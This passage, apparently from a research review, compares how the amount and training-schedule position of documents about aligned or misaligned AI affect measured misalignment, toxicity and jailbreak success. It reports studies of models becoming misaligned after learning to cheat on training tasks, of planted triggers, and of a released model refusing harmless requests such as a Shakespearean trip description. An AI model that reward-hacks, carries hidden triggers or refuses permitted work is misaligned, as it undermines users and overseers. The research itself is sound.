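The most surprising result is in the second row, where a model trained only on the safest pages was easier to misuse than one trained on everything, apparently because its training data had no harmful material from which it could learn how to respond. Deleting harmful text was therefore a poor substitute for value text in this experiment. Tice and colleagues found otherwise when they filtered text about AI, but their filter removed different material and their test required different abilities. Refusing a harmful request takes some recognition of harm, while picking the less power-hungry of two options may not.

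The steps give little guidance on how much text is needed, because each adds a new kind of text, so the fall from 43.8% to 20.0% mixes the effects of more text and more variety. The order matters too, since the last addition had the least left to improve. By Maini and colleagues' own figures, moral education lowered the rate by 5.1 points, compared with 8.5 for the refusal dialogues and 10.2 for the rewritten pages, although they write that it brought the largest gain. The rate was at its lowest after moral education was added.

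The researchers inserted a warning tag at random positions in pages they judged unsafe, and tested filling 3%, 5% and 10% of the page with it. Attack success was lowest at 5%, so more tagging was not always better.

Too much refusal text might also make a model refuse harmless requests. Maini and colleagues did not find this problem on 300 requests that merely sound dangerous, although elsewhere in their paper they acknowledge a modest loss of helpfulness. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports clearer failures in the same released model, which refused to write about a trip to Japan in Shakespearean style and to help design an advertisement for diapers. These examples were hand-picked, so they don't show how often the model refuses harmless requests. The competing method in *Beyond Safe Data*, which places short reflections on safety in the pretraining text, lowered the base model's attack success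 rate from 9.9% to 2.9%, and a variant reached 1.0%.

### Studies that vary the amount

The best-designed experiment on dose used the opposite of value text. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one-billion-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens of clean web text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. They raised the share of 4chan posts from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, kept the clean text the same, and trained each version twice with different seeds.

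Before any correction, more toxic text made the model's output more toxic, as one would expect, at least up to 20%. After correction the relation turned around. The table shows toxicity scores after preference training, on two standard sets of prompts, with lower scores better:

| Toxic share of pretraining data | Toxigen | Real Toxicity Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.9 | 29.7 |
| 5% | 33.9 | 19.9 |
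| 10% | 27.5 | 13.0 |
| 15% | 26.9 | 13.2 |
| 20% | 29.3 | 16.0 |

The best share of toxic text is between 10% and 15%, and beyond that the benefit starts to reverse. Li and colleagues found the same pattern when they instead steered the model by shifting its internal activations away from toxicity while it generated text. The best share there was 10%. With medium-strength steering, the Toxigen score was 28.3 for the clean model and 8.2 for the model trained with 10% toxic text. With supervised fine-tuning, the pattern was the same but the effect was very small, with scores between 37 and 40 throughout.

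Their explanation is geometric. A network with more concepts than dimensions has to store several concepts along overlapping directions. If v_i is the unit vector for concept i, its entanglement is

E_i = max over j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|

An entanglement value near 1 means that another concept lies along almost the same line, so changing one also changes the other. In a toy network with 12 features and 4 dimensions, features that were rare in the data were more entangled than common ones, and adding data reduced their entanglement to the level of the rest. A model trained on little abusive text would then have no distinct direction for abuse that post-training could suppress. Consistent with this, simple classifiers detected toxicity from internal activations more accurately in the model trained with 25% toxic text than in the clean one.

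The 10% figure should not be read as a recommended share, because the number of toxic tokens rose along with their share, the models were tiny, and Li and colleagues say practitioners should find the best figure by experiment. The choice of when to measure does carry over to value text. Anyone who had set the amount by looking at base models would have picked 0%, which gave the worst results of all after preference training.

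*Bioalignment* (2026) has a proper series of doses for a value, though an unusual one. The value is openness to biological solutions to engineering problems as opposed to synthetic ones. On its scale, zero means no preference and negative scores favour the synthetic option. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters started at about −0.14. The researchers trained it further on a quarter, a half, three quarters or all of a 22-million-token corpus:

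| Tokens | Final score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 million | −0.009 | +0.132 |
| 11 million | +0.041 | +0.182 |
| 16.5 million | +0.029 | +0.170 |
| 22 million | +0.032 | +0.173 |

The smallest dose produced nearly three quarters of the largest change, and adding text beyond 11 million tokens didn't help. The differences among the three larger doses are probably noise. In one run, the score settled within 200 steps and then fluctuated around zero with a standard deviation of 0.036, much larger than the differences between those doses. The curve is flat because the smallest dose tested was too large. Testing half a million tokens, about what Souly and colleagues needed to plant a trigger, would have been more informative than adding the fourth quarter of the corpus. Removing a mild preference that few people have thought about is also probably easier than instilling honesty under pressure.

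Among experiments on larger models, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* covers the widest range of value text, from 1 million to 1 billion tokens. The models had 12, 27 and about 110 billion parameters, and the value text was always mixed half and half with ordinary text. In the shipping task, some models trained on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. Fine-tuning then used 8,192 examples in which both motives lead to the same choice. When the motives conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time if it had trained on 190 million tokens of charter documents, and chose profit 92% of the time if it had instead trained on as many tokens about profit.

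Across the whole range, though, even large changes in the number of midtraining tokens affected behavior less than changes in the mix of fine-tuning examples. When 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples, or 2%, favored profit over the charter, charter-following in that model dropped from 90% to 13%. At least for a made-up motive like this one, a developer gains more by removing a few contrary examples from post-training than by doubling the value text.

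A fourth model, with 4 billion parameters, did not respond at 1, 5 or 50 million tokens. Its small size alone cannot explain this, because the 3-billion-parameter model in *Bioalignment* shifted after 5.5 million. Following a charter with several clauses is harder to learn than leaning towards biology, and the minimum amount of text needed, if there is one, probably depends on the combination of value and model.

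Using more text can also give worse results. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents stating that AI systems may misbehave in one marked context and behave normally everywhere else. They then fine-tuned it on harmful advice inside that context and tested it outside. In the main experiment, which used 300 million tokens each of these documents and ordinary text, the rate of harmful advice fell from 49% to 21%. They also tried nine doses between 10 million and 1.8 billion tokens. Ten million had little effect, and 1.8 billion worked less well than the 300 million in the main experiment, with no steady trend in between. When half of a training stage is value text, a larger dose also means more gradient steps, so the documents themselves may not have caused the worse result. The method also did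 not work reliably in models of 30 and 550 billion parameters from the same family. Since the documents allow misbehavior in one context to prevent it elsewhere, the results on dose may not apply to plain value text.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested whether value text could stop a model that learns to cheat on its training tasks from becoming misaligned in general. Synthetic documents made up 50%, 10% or 1% of the mix (roughly 56,000, 11,000 or 1,500 documents). Misalignment rose above the baseline at all three doses. It was only slightly higher in the more diluted mixes, although the number of documents fell almost fortyfold.

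*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) provides similar evidence from a much broader comparison. AI agents devised 1,601 training methods against failures such as hallucination and social bias, and the size of the training set is known for 1,449 of them. For most of the failures, methods that used more data did not score better. The amount of data varied by failure, with about ten times as many examples for hallucination as for social bias. The methods also differed in their objectives, filtering and settings, so adding data to any one method might still help.

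### The doses side by side

In the late-stage experiments, a few million to a few hundred million tokens of value text were usually enough to produce whatever effect there was. Beyond that, the kind of document and the post-training data mattered more than the amount. The amounts varied widely even among studies mainly concerned with how long an effect lasts. Brazilek and Tidmarsh used 3,000 documents, or about 5 million tokens, while a test by OpenAI used about 340 million tokens. Most of these runs concentrated the value text in a short stage at the very end. For value text spread thinly through pretraining, the only data come from Tice and colleagues, who tested a single amount, so they don't show how the effect changes with the amount. A developer with a 15-trillion-token corpus would have to guess whether 5 billion tokens would still work or whether 150 billion are necessary.

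The shares in the table are upper limits for models that others had pretrained, because those models had already trained on trillions of tokens.

| Study | Model size (parameters) | Tokens of value text | Share of whole run | Local share | Effect | Doses tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues, aligned documents | 6.9 billion | 5.5 billion | 1% | 1% | misalignment rate 45% to 9% | 1 |
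| Tice and colleagues, misaligned documents | 6.9 billion | 5.5 billion | 1% | 1% | misalignment rate 45% to 51% | 1 |
| Tice and colleagues, rewritten fiction | 6.9 billion | 0.9 billion | 0.2% | 2% | far weaker than scenario documents | 1 |
| Maini and colleagues | 1.7 billion | about 100 billion rewritten, plus refusals and essays | – | – | attack success 38.8% to 20.0% | 1 of each kind |
| Li and colleagues (toxic text) | 1 billion | 0 to over 5 billion | 0–25% | 0–25% | least toxic after correction at 10–15% | 6 |
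| *Bioalignment* | 3 billion | 5.5 to 22 million | under 0.01% | – | most of the shift at the smallest dose | 4 |
| *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* | 12 to 110 billion | 1 million to 1 billion | under 0.01% | 50% | 90% charter-following at 190 million | several |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 120 billion | 10 million to 1.8 billion | under 0.01% | 50% | harmful advice 49% to 21% at 300 million | 9 |
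| *Shallow Beliefs* | – | about 1,500 to 56,000 documents | – | 1–50% | misalignment above baseline throughout | 3 |
| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | 8 billion | about 5 million | under 0.01% | – | – | – |

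## Why position in the schedule could matter

When a developer moves value text from the start of a run to its end, at least five things change together. Less training follows the text, and the learning rate may be lower. The same documents make up a larger part of the data around them, and the model is more capable when it trains on them. The text is also closer to the test in time and often in format. Some of these changes can strengthen the text's effect and others can weaken it, so late placement can work better in one run and worse in another.

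| What changes when value text comes later | Expected effect of the text | How to hold it fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Less training follows | Stronger | Give every model the same amount of other text after its last value document |
| Lower learning rate | Weaker, if the text falls within annealing | Train on the text at the same rate in both positions |
| Higher local share | Stronger or weaker | Spread the documents equally thinly in both positions |
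| More capable model | Stronger for difficult lessons, little change for simple ones | Train older and younger checkpoints on the same documents at the same rate |
| Closer to the test | Stronger on that test | Use a test format that no model has trained on recently |

### What later training leaves of an early update

Some of an early lesson fades even if the later text has nothing to do with it. Weight decay in AdamW shrinks whatever earlier steps contributed to the parameters. Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay*, start from the optimiser's update rule:

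θ_t = (1 − η_t λ) · θ_{t−1} − η_t · u_t

Here θ_t is the parameters after step t, η_t is the learning rate, λ is the weight decay, and u_t is the rescaled gradient, which is a running average of recent gradients divided by the square root of a running average of their squares. Wang and Aitchison point out that the whole rule also has the form of a running average. Substituting the rule into itself repeatedly shows that the final parameters are a weighted sum of all the updates in the run, plus a fraction of the starting values.

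Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, use the version for a changing learning rate. In a run of T steps, the update at step i has the weight

c_i = η_i λ · ∏_{j=i+1…T} (1 − η_j λ)

The factor η_i λ is the update's initial weight, and the product is the fraction of that weight remaining after all later steps. Because each η_j λ is tiny, that fraction is close to exp(−λ · Σ η_j), where the sum runs over the later steps.

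Suppose a model trains on 500 billion tokens in batches of 4.19 million, which takes about 119,000 steps. Assume an average learning rate of 1.56 × 10⁻⁴ and a weight decay of 0.1, which is typical for language models according to *Straight to Zero* (2025). An update's weight then halves roughly every 186 billion tokens, so an update from the very beginning keeps about 16% of its weight at the end of pretraining. A midtraining stage of 50 billion tokens, at an assumed average rate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, removes only 12% of what is left.

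These settings are not unusual. Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, trained a model on a trillion tokens in batches of 6 million, with a weight decay of 0.1 and a learning rate that fell from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 3 × 10⁻⁶. If the rate fell linearly or along a cosine curve, weight decay shrank the first updates to about 8% of their original size by the end of training.

By the same arithmetic, pretraining updates make up about 74% of the finished model's total weight in the 500-billion-token example, midtraining updates 12%, and the starting values 14%. Value text that fills 1% of both stages should therefore have about seven times as much weight as value text that fills 1% of midtraining alone. But when Tice and colleagues compared these two arrangements, the model with value text only in midtraining had a slightly lower misalignment rate, 6% against 9%. Shrinkage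 alone is a poor explanation for this result. The study's optimiser settings may differ from those assumed here. But with pretraining as in the example, midtraining updates would outweigh pretraining updates only if the product of learning rate and weight decay in midtraining were at least about 4.7 times the assumed value.

### What the running average leaves out

The formula gives the weight of each update but not its direction. Suppose d is a direction in parameter space along which the model becomes more honest. Writing x_i for −u_i/λ, the quantity being averaged, the contribution of all training along that direction is

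Σ c_i · (x_i · d)

x_i · d is positive for a document that teaches honesty and negative for text that rewards deceit. For text on an unrelated subject, it should be about zero on average. A short stretch of contrary text can therefore undo an early lesson that still has most of its weight, and later text that relies on the lesson can restore it after shrinkage has removed nearly all of the original update.

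This restoration matters a great deal in long runs. Soofi S, the German-English model described earlier, trained at a constant learning rate of 0.001 for 20 trillion tokens. With a weight decay of 0.1, an update would shrink by half every 174 billion tokens, or more than a hundred times over that period. No measurable part of the updates from the first trillion tokens would remain. The model can still write grammatical German at the end because it relearns the grammar from every later German document. A value that appears only in early documents is not relearned this way unless ordinary text happens to support it.

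Bergsma and colleagues found a further problem with the running average when they measured what finished models had retained. They computed each finished model's loss on its training batches, in their original order, and called the result a training re-evaluation curve. Low points mark the batches the finished model fits best. The curve did not mirror the weights c_i, as it would if they explained everything, because early batches had less influence than their weights implied. They attribute this to drift, in which the best parameters for an old batch move away from where its update pointed as the rest of the model changes.

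They account for drift with an extra factor. If t is the fraction of the run completed when the model trains on a batch, the predicted shape of the curve is

1 − c(t)^0.5 · t^m

where a larger m means that early batches count for less. The exponent m depends on the number of tokens per parameter and on the optimiser's settings. After Bergsma and colleagues fitted that relationship on models with 111 million parameters, their predictions had a correlation of about 0.98 with the measured curves of models up to 3.3 billion. The prediction is for loss on general text, though, and a low loss on a document about honesty doesn't guarantee honest behavior.

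### The falling learning rate

The effects described so far favor late placement, since a late update loses less weight and drifts less. But the learning rate η_i, the factor in front of the product, is small at the end of annealing, so updates made then have less weight to begin with. In one of Bergsma and colleagues' schedules, the learning rate dropped to a hundredth of its peak after 70% of the run. An update just before the drop has about a hundred times the weight of one just after it, and the remaining steps are too small to erase the earlier update.

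They tested this on 610-million-parameter models trained on 50 billion tokens, 5 billion of them from a mixture rich in code. For each of three learning-rate schedules, they trained ten models, putting the code-rich block in a different tenth of the run each time. The best place for the block was always the tenth where the re-evaluation curve was lowest. In the schedule where the learning rate dropped suddenly, that tenth came before the drop, although the ordinary training loss kept improving afterwards.

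The fast improvement in loss during annealing can mislead a developer about where to put scarce text. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* explains this improvement with the image of a river valley. At a high learning rate, the model bounces between the valley's sides while also moving downstream. When the rate falls, the model settles towards the valley floor, and the loss drops, revealing progress the model had mostly made already. On this account, a developer could credit text shown during annealing with improvement that came from earlier text.

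In an extreme case, Meta tried annealing its Llama 3 models on the training questions of a school-mathematics test and saw strong gains in the 8-billion-parameter model but none in the 405-billion one. Bergsma and colleagues point out that the larger model's annealing covered 40 million tokens in batches of 16 million, at a learning rate that started at 8 × 10⁻⁷ and fell to zero. The model therefore took only about three tiny steps, too few to change it noticeably.

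They also continued training a 3.9-billion-parameter model for 18 billion tokens and inserted 1.3 billion tokens with extra mathematics. Inserting them halfway through this extra stage worked better than inserting them at the end, at all three learning rates tried. The differences were small, as one would expect when the inserted text makes up 0.14% of all training. At the highest learning rate, the model was worse at mathematics after the extra stage than before it, even when the text was inserted halfway through.

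A larger rearrangement of the data leads to the same conclusion. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens of web text, either shuffled or sorted from the lowest to the highest quality score. The sorted order gave a clearly lower loss at a constant learning rate, but most of that advantage disappeared under the usual decaying schedules. They varied the length of the decay from nothing to 37% of the run and the final rate from the peak of 0.003 down to 0.00001. The sorted order helped less as the decay got longer or the final rate got lower.

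In one explanation, each gradient consists of a signal, which points towards steady improvement, and noise from the particular batch. Developers lower the learning rate during training to suppress the noise, but this also shrinks the model's steps along the signal. If the corpus is sorted so that the best documents come last, the model takes its smallest steps on them.

Part of the gain at a constant learning rate may have come from the choice of validation text, which was itself a high-quality selection. A model that finished on high-quality pages had therefore just trained on material similar to the test. Scores on standard benchmarks are less open to this objection, and they also improved when Luo and colleagues changed the schedule to suit the data.

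One change was to stop the decay at about a third of the peak learning rate. The other was to keep the rate constant and average the parameters of the last few checkpoints, which reduces noise without shrinking the updates. Combining sorting, moderate decay and averaging raised the average benchmark score by 1.64% over shuffled data with ordinary decay. *PCMind-2.1-Kaiyuan-2B Technical Report* (2025) and *Puro-2B* (2026) describe small open models whose developers adopted the averaging method, using six late checkpoints each. Tian et al. (*WSM*, 2026) also replaced decay with averaging during annealing on high-quality data, and report gains over the standard schedule of 3.5% on a mathematics test and 5.5% on a test of professional knowledge. A developer could try the same remedy for value text with little extra work, because it needs no new documents.

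In some annealing results, data added late in training can help even as the learning rate falls. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two schedules, each with and without extra curated data in the last 10% of training. With a schedule that holds the rate high and then lowers it sharply over that last tenth, adding the curated data gave the best score of the four. With a cosine schedule, which is already near its minimum by then, adding it made the score slightly worse. The report conjectures that a model needs some time at a workable learning rate to adjust to new data.

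These findings conflict less than they appear to. A decaying learning rate reduces the benefit of good data seen late in training but doesn't necessarily remove it, and a decay phase that starts from a high rate still includes many large updates. The Index experiment also increased the amount of curated text, whereas Luo and colleagues changed only the order. Value text in midtraining can also produce larger updates than text from the last part of pretraining, because the learning rate often rises again between the two stages.

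### Density and the gains from late upsampling

A developer with a fixed set of documents can make them denser by placing them in a shorter stage. To a first approximation, density by itself should make no difference. If s_i is the share of value text in batch i and η_i is the learning rate, the text's total contribution to the model's updates is roughly Σ η_i s_i. Halving the number of batches while doubling s_i leaves this sum unchanged if the learning rate stays the same.

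Packing value text together could make it more or less effective than this approximation predicts. It might raise the text's frequency above a threshold like the one Gu and colleagues found for facts. It might also waste some of the text, as very dense batches seemed to do in Souly and colleagues' experiments on planted triggers. A moderately dense stage could pass the threshold without wasting text, but neither study establishes a best density for values.

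Much of the enthusiasm for late data comes from an experiment that changed the data's density and position together. In *Does your data spark joy?*, Blakeney, Paul and colleagues (2024) trained 7-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens. For the last part of the run, they dropped the least filtered web pages and raised the share of specialised text from 7% to 35% and that of code from 22% to 35%. They call this domain upsampling.

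| Part of the run with the new mixture | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Programming (HumanEval) | Average over a broad test suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7 | 14.7 | 17.2 | 35.4 |
| Last 5% | 40.2 | 17.0 | 18.5 | 37.6 |
| Last 10% | 43.2 | 20.5 | 20.4 | 38.5 |
| Last 20% | 42.6 | 23.0 | 23.4 | 39.3 |
| Last 30% | 41.8 | 24.6 | 24.2 | 38.9 |

Fifty billion tokens of the new mixture raised the knowledge score by 4.5 points. Blakeney and colleagues recommend using it for the last 10% to 20% of training, since general scores stop improving when it is used for longer. They take the decline at 30% as a sign that the mixture would do worse if used from the start.

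The experiment can't show that the model would have learned less from the same text if it had come earlier. By Blakeney and colleagues' figures, the model with 20% upsampling trained on about 127 billion tokens of specialised text, compared with 72 billion for the model without it. No model got the larger amount spread evenly through the run. They acknowledge that some other mixture, used for the whole run, might do equally well, though finding it would be expensive. They also used a different optimiser from AdamW, so the shrinkage figures above don't apply directly.

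In a variation on the experiment, the new mixture left out the mathematical datasets and was used for the last 10% of training, about a hundred billion tokens. The mathematics score fell to 11.4, below the 14.7 of the model whose mixture had never changed, and the knowledge score fell to 29.7. A developer who puts value text early and then changes the data mixture for midtraining risks a similar loss.

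### A more capable model and a nearer test

Early in training, a model may be unable to learn from a document that would teach it a lot later. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) supports this for ordinary text. Its experiments resumed training from checkpoints at a quarter, a half and three quarters of a run, and shifted sampling towards groups of examples that a reference model had learned at different times. The later the checkpoint, the later the reference model had learned the most useful group. Some other examples were no more informative than noise at a given point.

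This suggests that the difficulty of value text should influence when it appears in training. A sentence saying that an AI system told its operator the truth uses simple vocabulary and a familiar pattern, while a document that weighs a user's privacy against a risk to someone else requires the model to follow an argument. In the first few billion tokens, when the model is still learning basic syntax, it would probably learn little from such a document beyond its vocabulary. Waiting longer should add little once the model can follow the argument, which may happen long before midtraining.

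Value text placed late in training may also have an advantage because it is closer to the test. A base model's output tends to resemble what it trained on last, including the layout and subject matter, and developers tend to add material late in training that resembles their tests. In Tice and colleagues' runs, midtraining also introduced the multiple-choice format of their misalignment test. A model that learns about honest AI systems and that format in the same stage may connect the two more easily. Its advantage could then shrink in an open-ended conversation, even without further training.

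Models also retain information about when they trained on something. In *Fresh in memory* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a language model in six stages and recorded its activations on test prompts about material from each stage. The average activations for the six stages lay along a straight line, in the order of training. The pattern recurred in separate training runs, and further tests indicated that the model could use this information in its answers.

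The experiments tested whether training order is recoverable, which leaves open whether recency gives a lesson more influence over behavior. A model could in principle use information about order to treat recently learned values differently from older ones. The experiments also used several passes over small datasets in fine-tuning. The order of documents within one pass over trillions of tokens could leave a much fainter signal.

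### The case for starting early

The main argument for early placement is that later learning builds on what the model has already learned. A model that has learned to associate AI systems with honesty might interpret later stories about them accordingly, and so be more resistant to contrary examples. The effects of late placement discussed above don't account for this, because they are based on adding the value text to an otherwise unchanged model.

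Akter and colleagues provide the most cited evidence of this kind, although it concerns reasoning. They trained four 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on a trillion tokens each. One was trained only on general text. For the other three, worked problems and solutions in mathematics, code and science made up 20% of the data. They then fine-tuned the models on several sets of reasoning examples and applied reinforcement learning.

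The models that had trained on reasoning data in pretraining immediately scored higher, and their lead widened during post-training to 19% on the most difficult tests. The general-text model did not catch up even when it was given more fine-tuning data. In one comparison, adding a small high-quality dataset to pretraining made little difference to the base model but produced a further gain of 4% after fine-tuning.

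*Front-Loading Reasoning* compares using reasoning data before post-training with using it only in post-training. The data was in the mixture for the whole of pretraining, so despite the paper's title, the comparison doesn't show whether the first half of pretraining is a better place for it than the second. Midtraining on value text would count as "early" in this comparison. The amounts of data also differed greatly, with 200 billion tokens in pretraining and 4.8 million examples in fine-tuning.

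A stronger claim comes from research on critical learning periods. In animals, these are periods in early life when a temporary sensory deficit causes permanent damage. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reports similar effects in artificial networks, even those whose layers perform only linear operations, which makes them simple enough to analyse mathematically. The effects depend on the network's depth and the structure of its data. The paper links them to competition between sources of information, in which what a network learns from one source affects what it learns from another.

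If values worked this way, stories about treacherous machines could shape a model's idea of an AI system early in pretraining, and that idea would be hard to change with later value text. In its strict form, the theory predicts that no reasonable amount of late text would be enough. Tice and colleagues' midtraining-only model had a 6% misalignment rate, which contradicts that prediction, at least for choices in short written scenarios. A weaker version could still be true, in which early value text changes how the model responds to post-training without much improving the base model's scores. Akter and colleagues saw a delayed effect like this for reasoning, so a fair test of early placement has to include post-trained models.

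## Experiments on early, late and continuous placement

Researchers first compared early and late placement by labelling ordinary text, without adding any documents. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens each. In the method that worked best, a program scored every sentence or line of code, and the researchers put a token meaning "good" or "bad" in front of it. The model learned to predict both kinds of text together with their labels. At test time, the researchers prompted it with the "good" token so that it would write text of that kind. They used this method to reduce toxic language, leaks of personal information and violations of a Python style guide.

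Korbak and colleagues trained one model on labelled text from start to finish. They trained others on plain text for the first 50% or 90% of the run and on labelled text for the remaining 1.66 billion or 300 million tokens. Labels throughout gave the best results on all three goals. For personal information, the average score was 0.0013 with labels throughout, 0.0018 with labels in the last half and 0.0023 with labels in the last tenth (lower is better). They also had another language model search for prompts that drew out personal information. Against the model with labels throughout, the search took ten rounds to reach the score it reached in one round against a late-labelled model.

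Korbak and colleagues conclude that developers should build in human preferences from the start of training. But the model with labels throughout also trained on two to eleven times as much labelled text as the others. Its toxicity score kept falling during training, with no sign of levelling off, so more labelled text would probably help wherever it was placed. To separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount, they would have needed a model with labels in the first half only.

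Introducing labels late also has a disadvantage that introducing value text late does not. A model trained on unlabeled text for the first half of the run learns to imitate toxic sentences, which it must then unlearn. By contrast, developers can add documents about AI systems early or late without changing the rest of the corpus.

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) contrasts these results with those for PaLM 2, a much larger Google model whose developers labelled only a fraction of the pretraining documents and still cut toxicity drastically. A developer may therefore not need to label the whole corpus, but the PaLM 2 result doesn't show when in the run the labelled documents should appear.

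### The same kind of document at three points in the schedule

The most direct evidence on value text comes from Tice and colleagues, who compared three placements. The text appeared throughout pretraining and midtraining (5.5 billion tokens), only in midtraining (500 million), or only in a short stage of continued pretraining after midtraining (500 million, mixed half and half with text repeated from midtraining). They tested each placement with documents about well-behaved AI systems and, separately, with documents about misbehaving ones. All models then received the same post-training, about 4 billion tokens of supervised fine-tuning followed by preference training. The table gives misalignment rates in percent. "First" is the set of questions on which the documents were based, and "textbook" is the held-out set. The "HHH" columns show results with a system prompt describing the model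 as a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

| Documents and placement | Base, first | Base, textbook | Post-trained, first | Post-trained, textbook | Post-trained with HHH, first | Post-trained with HHH, textbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 44.7 | 39.6 | 34.9 | 29.2 | 33.5 | 31.3 |
| Aligned, throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 13.2 | 9.6 | 9.3 | 7.1 |
| Aligned, midtraining only | 6.0 | 4.3 | 24.2 | 21.6 | 13.8 | 13.3 |
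| Aligned, continued pretraining | 0.9 | 0.6 | 15.2 | 12.6 | 9.4 | 8.7 |
| Misaligned, throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 | 26.9 | 19.0 | 20.9 | 14.5 |
| Misaligned, midtraining only | 67.2 | 59.8 | 44.6 | 37.9 | 42.3 | 38.0 |
| Misaligned, continued pretraining | 73.5 | 67.9 | 45.7 | 39.0 | 42.6 | 38.1 |

Among the base models, documents had a larger effect the later they came in training, for both kinds of document and both sets of questions. Continued pretraining almost eliminated misaligned choices, so a developer who tested only base models would choose it.

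Post-training moved the model with aligned documents throughout from worst of the three to best, and the midtraining-only model from second place to last. The best two differ by only 2 points without a system prompt, about what one would expect from the variation across prompt wordings alone, and by 0.1 points with the HHH prompt.

Some of this change may come from a difference in the prompts. The prompts for base models began with a statement that the model was an AI, but post-trained models tested without a system prompt got no such statement. Tice and colleagues also tested the post-trained models with the system prompt "You are an AI assistant", which is a closer comparison. The control then scored 41.0% on the first set, against 12.4% for documents throughout, 20.2% for midtraining only and 14.4% for continued pretraining. With this prompt, the model with documents throughout kept about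 81% of the lead over the control that it had as a base model. The continued-pretraining model kept 61% and the midtraining-only model 54%.

The effect of early documents therefore survived post-training better, even though it had looked weaker beforehand. Akter and colleagues saw a similar delayed effect with reasoning data.

### How much of the benefit midtraining captures

Tice and colleagues write that documents placed only in midtraining capture the majority of the benefit. This matters commercially, because a developer can redo midtraining for about a tenth of the cost of a full run. One way to check the claim is to divide each late model's improvement over the control by the improvement from documents throughout:

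| System prompt after post-training | Midtraining only, first | Midtraining only, textbook | Continued pretraining, first | Continued pretraining, textbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 39% | 91% | 85% |
| AI assistant | 73% | 65% | 93% | 87% |
| Helpful AI assistant | 69% | 60% | 99% | 93% |
| Helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant | 81% | 74% | nearly 100% | 93% |

The claim holds for base models, where midtraining alone did slightly better than including documents throughout training. After post-training, it holds with any of the three system prompts but not without one. The midtraining-only model was also more sensitive to question wording. Its standard error across the eight versions was 2 to 3 points on the first set, compared with 1.5 or less for the other two models with aligned documents.

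The evidence is better for continued pretraining, which used an eleventh of the documents and captured at least 85% of the benefit in every comparison. It requires only a billion tokens of extra training, so a developer can add it to a finished base model and try several versions. Late placement also seems to reduce general ability less. Both late-placement models averaged 47% on the tests of knowledge and reasoning, two points above the model trained on the documents throughout, though a difference this small could easily be chance variation between runs.

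Choices unrelated to placement can matter as much. Tice and colleagues also tested Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model, which had not trained on their documents. It scored 15.2% without a system prompt, the same as their continued-pretraining model. The older Olmo 2 scored 7.7% with the HHH prompt, lower than every model in the first table. Both Olmo models are stronger and had more extensive post-training than the 6.9-billion-parameter models, so a placement effect measured on the 6.9-billion-parameter models may shrink in a better training pipeline.

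### Equal doses, unequal results

The late models trained on the same number of value-text tokens, but a token counts for more when the learning rate is higher. The sum Σ η_i s_i introduced earlier, which weights each batch's share of value text by the learning rate, takes this into account. Every batch held 4.19 million tokens, and the learning rate in each stage fell along a cosine curve, so its average was halfway between the highest and lowest values:

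| Stage | Steps | Average learning rate | Share of value text | Weighted dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | about 119,200 | 1.56 × 10⁻⁴ | 1% | 0.186 |
| Midtraining | about 11,900 | 1.125 × 10⁻⁴ | 1% | 0.013 |
| Continued pretraining | about 240 | 1.125 × 10⁻⁴ | 50% | 0.013 |

A model with documents throughout received the pretraining and midtraining doses combined, about 0.20, which is 15 times the dose of either late model. A weight decay of 0.1 would shrink the early updates and reduce the ratio to about seven. The model with documents throughout still had a higher misalignment rate before post-training than either late model, so the effect does not grow in proportion to the dose. After post-training, the dose 15 times larger gave it a lead of at most about 3 points over continued pretraining.

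The two late models had equal doses, but their misalignment rates after post-training were 24.2% and 15.2%. Learning rates cannot explain this gap, nor can weight decay, which would favor the later documents by only about 7%. Some other difference between the models must be responsible.

One possible explanation is the local share of value documents. A midtraining batch contained about 57 of them, while a continued-pretraining batch contained about 2,800. Very dense batches can waste some of the material, as they did in Souly and colleagues' experiments, but any such waste was evidently not decisive here. Another possible explanation is recency. About 25 billion tokens of other training followed the average value document in midtraining before post-training began, compared with half a billion in continued pretraining.

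Extra training could also contribute, because the continued-pretraining model trained on a billion more tokens than the control. Tice and colleagues report no control that received a billion tokens of ordinary text at that point. The run with misaligned documents partly substitutes for one. Adding those documents in the same way raised the misalignment rate, so continued pretraining does not reduce misalignment by itself.

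The results for misaligned documents also cast doubt on density and recency as general explanations. If the effects of dense or recent text persisted better through post-training, the model trained on misaligned documents in continued pretraining should have remained clearly worse than the one trained on them in midtraining. After post-training, the two scored practically the same, at 45.7% and 44.6% respectively.

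The remaining possible explanation is chance, because Tice and colleagues trained each version only once. The control and all the late models in the first table came from the same pretraining run, while each model with documents throughout had its own, with the data in a different order. Differences between continuous and late placement may therefore partly reflect differences between pretraining runs.

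A second set of models gives some idea of how far chance matters. Tice and colleagues repeated the three placements of aligned documents on the corpus from which they had filtered text about AI:

| Filtered corpus, first set | Base | Post-trained | Post-trained with HHH |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 30.9 | 30.8 | 27.7 |
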